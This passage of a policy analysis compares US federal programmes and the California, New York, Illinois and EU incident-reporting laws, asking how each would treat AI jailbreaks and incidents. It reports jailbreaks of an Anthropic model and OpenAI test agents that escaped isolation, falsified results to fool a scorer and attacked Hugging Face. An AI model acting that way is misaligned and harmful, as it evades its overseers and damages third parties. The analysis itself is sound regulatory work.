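Gold Eagle's platform collects AI-generated reports, removes overlaps and identifies the urgent ones. It then passes selected reports to VINCE, the existing system that the CERT Coordination Center uses to arrange fixes with software makers. The CERT centre and CISA already rank flaws with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a decision method that CISA prefers to numerical scores. It is not known whether Gold Eagle uses the same method to select reports. At launch, the government had published no guidance on how prioritisation would work, how companies could take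 part, or who could see their submissions.

Companies may find the second half of this route easier to trust than the first. The CERT centre's parent, the Software Engineering Institute, is a federally funded research centre that must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private industry. The National Law Review notes one complication in that the Defense Department sponsors the institute while the Treasury leads Gold Eagle. Federal rules limit the work such a centre can do for agencies other than its sponsor.

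### Jailbreaks and Gold Eagle

The phrase "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" probably means a place where AI helps to find flaws in other software, though it could also mean a place to report flaws in AI systems. Section 2(d) refers only to "software vulnerabilities" and patches for them. When the White House launched Gold Eagle, it described the goal as securing the nation's "software and networks". No official description mentions jailbreaks, though no published rule excludes them.

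Gold Eagle's design would also suit jailbreaks poorly, because it gets patches to the many organisations that run a piece of software, whereas the developer of a hosted AI model can change its classifier centrally without distributing anything. The clearinghouse would have had almost nothing to do in response to Amazon's findings about Fable 5, since the software flaws needed no new patch and the jailbreak was not a software vulnerability in the ordinary sense.

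Some incidents may fall only partly within Gold Eagle's scope. It could take the two software vulnerabilities that CAISI used against ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but perhaps not the agent hijacking that made them dangerous. Reports go from Gold Eagle to VINCE, but there is no sign that a jailbreak reported directly to VINCE would reach the officials who run Gold Eagle.

### Legal protection for companies that share

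Companies have relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect them from certain lawsuits when they voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another or with the government. Congress set the Act to expire on September 30, 2025. It has since lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

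When Gold Eagle began, the Act was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill moved that date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Act's protections are still in force in early December but will end within days unless Congress extends them.

The House has passed a longer extension, through 2035, as part of the annual defence bill. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep the extension in the final bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). Maggie Hassan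 takes over the committee in January, which may reduce Paul's influence over the renewal.

Renewal would help Gold Eagle more clearly than it would help labs that want to share jailbreaks. The Act counts a method of defeating a "security control" as a threat indicator, but it defines a security control as one that protects an information system or the data in it. A classifier that stops a model from writing ransomware mainly protects other people's computers. A lab's lawyers could argue that the classifier is a security control, but they could not be certain. The House version would add a definition of AI to the Act, but it is unclear whether this would resolve the question. A lab that fears lawsuits over a known jailbreak therefore has less assurance of legal protection than a bank that reports a flaw in its payment software.

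### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is also voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications.

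On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and Susie Wiles and has 120 days to assess AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal government's role, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. If the period began with the announcement, the assessment is due around February 1, 2027. Intelligence agencies had already sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, and Clayton's appointment makes them more likely to get it.

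Members of the task force met the accord's signatories on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process to make sure its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

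These commitments address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an auditor might have questioned OpenAI's decision to keep testing after June 27. But the auditor works for the company, and the milestones the White House listed don't require anyone to tell the government what the auditor finds.

At the same meeting, the participants repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials and labs can evidently agree on how serious a danger is, but outsiders still had only their conclusion, as they did when Anthropic reported CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards.

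CAISI has become weaker. It is now formally the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, reports that in November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Outsiders would have trouble telling which was happening without published reports.

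### A standing process for jailbreak reports

Neither federal programme clearly covers jailbreaks found after a model's release. The framework covers the weeks before release, and Gold Eagle handles software. The standing process that CNAS proposed in June, in a plan by Ben Hayum, would fill this gap. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce and grade each reported jailbreak, test variants of the attack, and coordinate information sharing across the government.

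Testing variants would have been the most useful step in June, because Anthropic's baseline comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. A few days of testing might have shown whether the danger was real before the Commerce Department had to decide how long to keep the restrictions.

Hayum also proposes monthly meetings with developers, which would help officials keep up with new attacks and defences. An official who knew only that Anthropic's new defence had held in January 2026 would have been poorly prepared to judge a report in March, after UK AISI had published its stronger attack method.

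The proposal does not specify who may submit a report, how soon the agencies must finish an assessment, or whether the developer may see the evidence and reply. A developer could therefore still receive a verdict it had no way to check. The proposal also does not require the Commerce Department to wait for the assessment, so without a deadline, a hurried official could act before the testers had finished.

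The NSA might want to keep a good jailbreak for its own use. CAISI has no such motive, but it would need more staff and a permanent director to handle urgent reports reliably. Congress could give CAISI a legal mandate to run the process and to call on the NSA for classified tests. Researchers and labs would then know where to send a report, and the White House would find it harder to suppress CAISI's findings.

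## Laws that require developers to report incidents

No US federal programme requires developers to report jailbreaks, but three states and the European Union have passed laws requiring reports of some AI incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

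These laws mostly concern harm that has already happened. If a jailbreak has not hurt anyone, the state laws do not require the developer to report it, and EU regulators would probably learn of it only when the developer updated its risk documents.

### The four regimes compared

The state columns below use an unofficial copy of the California law, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the official texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU column combines the AI Act with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act.

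| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | The same definition | The same definition | A serious incident |
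| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning such facts | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
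| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests, but officials may share reports with other agencies | The same | The same | Covered by the Act's confidentiality rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to demand evidence or test a model | None in the Act | None in the Act, but the office can add reporting rules | None in the Act, but independent audits begin in 2028 | Yes |

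All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The states require every frontier developer to report incidents but can fine only large developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the previous year. A smaller developer of an equally powerful model could ignore the duty without risking a fine under these laws. Even for large developers the fines are small, since a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

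### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It is any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
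- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its own developer, not a person who tricks a classifier with a prompt. The exception for tests makes sense because labs deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and would do this less if each deception started a legal deadline for reporting.

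The other clauses leave large gaps. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody died or was injured, or the theft led to a catastrophe. A model could escape its developer's control and destroy valuable data without triggering the loss-of-control clause. The definition of weight theft that governs reporting omits property damage, although California's lawmakers evidently considered it, because a separate chapter of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers includes it in its own definition.

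"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight"; or evading the control of its developer or user.

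If a person uses a jailbroken model to hack a power company, the attack therefore may not qualify, however much damage it does, because a human was directing the model. The list of weapons does not include conventional bombs. So neither the bomb nor the electrical grid attack in GAO's chatbot tests would clearly fit the definition, even if someone had carried out the plans and killed hundreds of people.

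The law is also unclear about how much harm must occur before a developer has to report it. If a chatbot helps someone make a chemical weapon that injures ten people, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, because fewer than 50 people were hurt. A regulator could answer that there was a risk of catastrophe, that it began to materialise, and that the law requires only "harm" to result. The developer's reading fits the wording slightly better, but the regulator's is closer to the law's purpose. California's legislature wrote that incident reports should inform officials of "ongoing and emerging risks", and officials would learn of those risks too late if developers didn't have to report until more than 50 people had been hurt.

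Under the state laws, information does not create a catastrophic risk if people can already get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's baseline comparison in the argument over Fable 5 would not be enough, because it used only other foundation models. The company would have to point to a source such as a textbook, a website or a conventional hacking tool. This rule prevents a lab from using another lab's weak safeguards to excuse its own, a problem that the industry's severity scales have not solved.

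### The EU's serious incidents and near misses

The AI Act's definition is broader. According to the text quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, and the definition applies whether or not a human was directing the model.

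The code of practice sets a different deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

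These reports would contain much more than the "short and plain statement" the states ask for. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and any way someone got around the safeguards. If a jailbreak led to serious harm, the AI Office should therefore receive the kind of evidence that was missing from the public argument over Amazon's report.

The code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. A developer could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms listed in the Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, the code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives developers some leeway. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft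 guidance on incidents, but it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission published a reporting template for these models that November. The template helps developers that have already decided to report, but not those deciding whether they must.

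A developer may still have to tell the AI Office about a harmless jailbreak by updating its Model Report. Developers that follow the code must send the office this report before releasing a model, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report if something materially undermines the explanation. One of the code's examples is a "near miss", which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

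Suppose a lab's Model Report relies on classifiers to keep a model from helping with biological weapons, and a researcher finds a prompt that reliably defeats them. The prompt clearly undermines the report's explanation, even if nobody has misused it. But the lab decides whether the damage is "material", and it only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office gets access within five business days after the lab approves the update. By then the lab may have fixed the jailbreak, so this route is better suited to long-term supervision than to emergencies.

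### Three events under the four regimes

New York's and Illinois's laws were not in force when the first two events below took place, so the results under those laws are hypothetical for these events. The EU's duties were in force, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

| Event | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's finding on Fable 5, June 2026 | No report due | No report due | No incident report; possibly an updated Model Report |
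| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Arguable, because of the deception clause | Arguable, with a shorter deadline | Probably due under the code; less certain under the Act |
| A universal jailbreak that a researcher reports privately | No report due | No report due | No incident report; probably an updated Model Report |

The state laws do not require developers to report a danger that has yet to cause harm. Amazon's finding harmed nobody, so it would not have required a report to California, even though it led the Commerce Department to restrict a model worldwide. In the EU, whether the finding required a report depends on whether it undermined Anthropic's case for releasing the model. That depends on what else the technique could unlock, which is disputed.

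The Hugging Face break-in is much harder to classify. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. Their conduct matches the definition of catastrophic risk, but the scale of the harm does not, because the known damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was injured.

The deception clause is the last one that might apply. Some agents falsified commands and results while looking for ways to fool the test's automated scorer. They also escaped OpenAI's isolation. OpenAI could argue that the deception and the escape were separate acts, because the agents escaped through a software flaw and aimed their deception at a scorer, which is neither a control nor a monitor. California could answer that developers use scorers to monitor what their models can do, and that hundreds of agents joining an attack demonstrates increased risk. The exception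 for tests probably would not help OpenAI, since the benchmark was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. A cautious company would have filed a report, but a court could reasonably decide that the law did not require one.

If a report was due, the deadline would have depended on the state. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it would have been July 23 in New York and Illinois and August 4 in California. But New York and Illinois count from when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. OpenAI's on-call staff knew on June 27 that test agents had got around their isolation. Those facts were probably not enough to require a report, because they showed a breach of isolation without clear deception. If they were enough, the report would have been due on June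 30, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. This kind of deadline gives a company a reason to make sure that warnings reach someone who understands them.

Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had until July 25 to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether the Act itself required a report depends on whether copying private source code is "serious harm to property", or whether the agents exposed personal data that EU law protects. Although the rules concern products on the market, the code covers a model's entire life cycle, including development. This matters because an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

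The state laws do not require developers to report a universal jailbreak that a researcher discloses privately and that causes no harm. Suppose the researcher gets step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, as Barton-Cooper did from xAI's model in October 2025. Expert-level help with such a weapon is the first kind of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But no harm resulted, because only the researcher received the guidance, so the jailbreak is not a critical safety incident. The 24-hour deadline covers only such incidents, so it does not apply. The researcher could use the form that California must provide for members of the public, but the state has to review only developers' reports.

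SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew of a working universal jailbreak for chemical weapons and told customers that nobody had found one might break this rule, even though it had no duty to report the jailbreak. New York and Illinois have the same ban.

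The EU code also offers some researchers protection that the biology bounties lack. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. A developer can delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. It is unclear whether bounty participants count as independent evaluators. If they do, an agreement that bars them from publishing even after a fix would be hard to reconcile with the code.

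### What officials receive and can check

California has not published an official summary of what it has received in the law's first year. From January 1, 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. These summaries may reveal little, because the laws may cover so few companies that officials have to leave out almost every detail to keep an incident anonymous. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies worldwide would be subject to its strictest rules, and the state laws, which have a higher threshold, may cover no more.

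The offices that receive the reports were not set up to evaluate AI models. California's and Illinois's normally handle disasters such as fires and floods, and New York's new office belongs to a department that regulates banks and insurers. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, which should help them hire specialists, but California's law includes no such charge. All three states may forward reports to the federal government, so CAISI could supply the missing expertise, but nothing requires the states to ask for its help or CAISI to give it.

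None of the state laws lets the office that receives reports demand prompts or transcripts, or run the developer's model. A California official who doubted a developer's account could ask questions, and the attorney general could sue and then seek evidence in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair, though SB 53 does support some whistleblowers. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to state or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

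The EU has the strongest powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand information and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model directly. It can also start an evaluation after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules also covered the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The AI Office could use these powers to run a disputed jailbreak on the exact version of the model, which nobody outside the companies and the US government could do in June.

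The EU's AI Office needs enough skilled staff to implement the AI Act. When the code of practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025, the experts who had led its drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments in frontier AI. They cited UK AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, as a model because it recruits actively, hires quickly and pays technical staff unusually well for a government body.

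American law could also limit EU regulators' access to models. Under the June export order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give officials in Brussels access to Fable 5. If the AI Office asked to test a model under a similar order today, the developer would need the US government's permission to comply. The code addresses a milder version of this conflict by letting developers redact their Model Reports where national security laws require it. An EU regulator might therefore be unable to see the evidence about the most dangerous capabilities, even though it has a legal right to test the model.

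### Illinois's independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a similar audit requirement.

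The audit does not directly cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the law. But the developer must follow its own framework, which has to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore check whether the company had a working process for passing on warnings. In a case like OpenAI's, the auditor could ask who saw the June 27 alert, whom they told, and whether the framework required them to do more.

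Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but auditors don't have to say whether the redactions made the company look better or worse. METR included such a statement in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

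There may not be enough qualified auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the later start date gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build expertise. The work could begin earlier because the six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An auditor who knows the company well will work faster but may become less willing to criticize a regular client.

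### The argument over mandatory reporting

California's legislature justified SB 53 by finding that voluntary disclosure was inconsistent and that some developers gave the public too little information. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes an approach that starts with structured transparency and gathers evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said the state had a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks while AI promised advances in medicine and science, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

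The events of 2026 support some legal duty to report incidents. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's announcement. A duty to report them would have given it a reason to search its records sooner. But the state laws do not clearly impose that duty, so these events are a better argument for reporting rules in general than for the existing ones.

One objection is that companies will face too many deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul called New York's law part of a "unified benchmark" with California's, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), described it as "another unique state standard", partly because of its 72-hour deadline. If a lab learns on March 1, 2027, that its model has carried out a catastrophic cyberattack, it must report to New York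 and two Illinois offices by March 4, to the EU by March 6 and to California by March 16. If lives are in imminent danger, it must also warn an appropriate authority by March 2.

Reporting to several states is a nuisance, but probably not a serious burden for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The states share a definition and ask for nearly the same facts, so a developer can write one report for the earliest deadline and send it to all of them. Each state also lets a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule that officials have designated as equivalent or stricter, although the developer would still have to send New York a copy, and Illinois requires the federal rule to include audits. The White House's voluntary framework is unlikely to be designated, because it reportedly lacked a process for public incident reporting.

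Over-reporting would be a more serious worry for a law that covered jailbreaks. If such a law had required a separate report for each universal jailbreak that FAR.AI found in July, that one study would have produced almost 700 reports, and officials might have missed the few that mattered. Current state laws have the opposite problem, since they would have required none of those reports.

A severity threshold would be a reasonable compromise. A law could require developers to report, within a few days, any jailbreak rated high or critical on a public scale, and let them summarise the rest every three months. The developer would still assign the first score, so the law would need to let the person who found the jailbreak or a technical agency challenge it. New York may be able to try this without a new statute, because its office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements"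 that promote safety and transparency. However, a developer might argue in court that the legislature never meant this to cover events that caused no harm.

Lawyers will also influence what companies write. On California's form, a company must explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a company reporting under the deception clause would have to state that its model had demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law exempts that statement from public records requests but does not prevent a court from using it as evidence. A careful lawyer would therefore keep the report as short as the law allows, or advise the company that the event did not qualify.

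New York and the EU have both tried to make it less risky for companies to report incidents candidly. New York lets a reporting company distinguish between what it controlled and what third parties did (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The EU's code recognises that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. The states could go further by barring people from using a prompt and honest report to prove negligence, while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. Victims could still sue, but would have to prove their case with other evidence.

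The state laws also face federal opposition. IAPP reports that New York enacted its law shortly after a White House executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A lab that tests or sells models under a classified contract might therefore be unable to tell California about an incident during that work.

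The companies' best argument for a federal law is that AI incidents rarely stay within one state and a national agency could build more expertise than several state offices. This is persuasive if Congress replaces the state laws with a reporting duty at least as strong and gives CAISI the staff to examine the reports. If Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them, labs in the United States will again decide whether to report most incidents to the government, and the EU's AI Office will have a clearer legal right than any American regulator to learn about an American model's failures.
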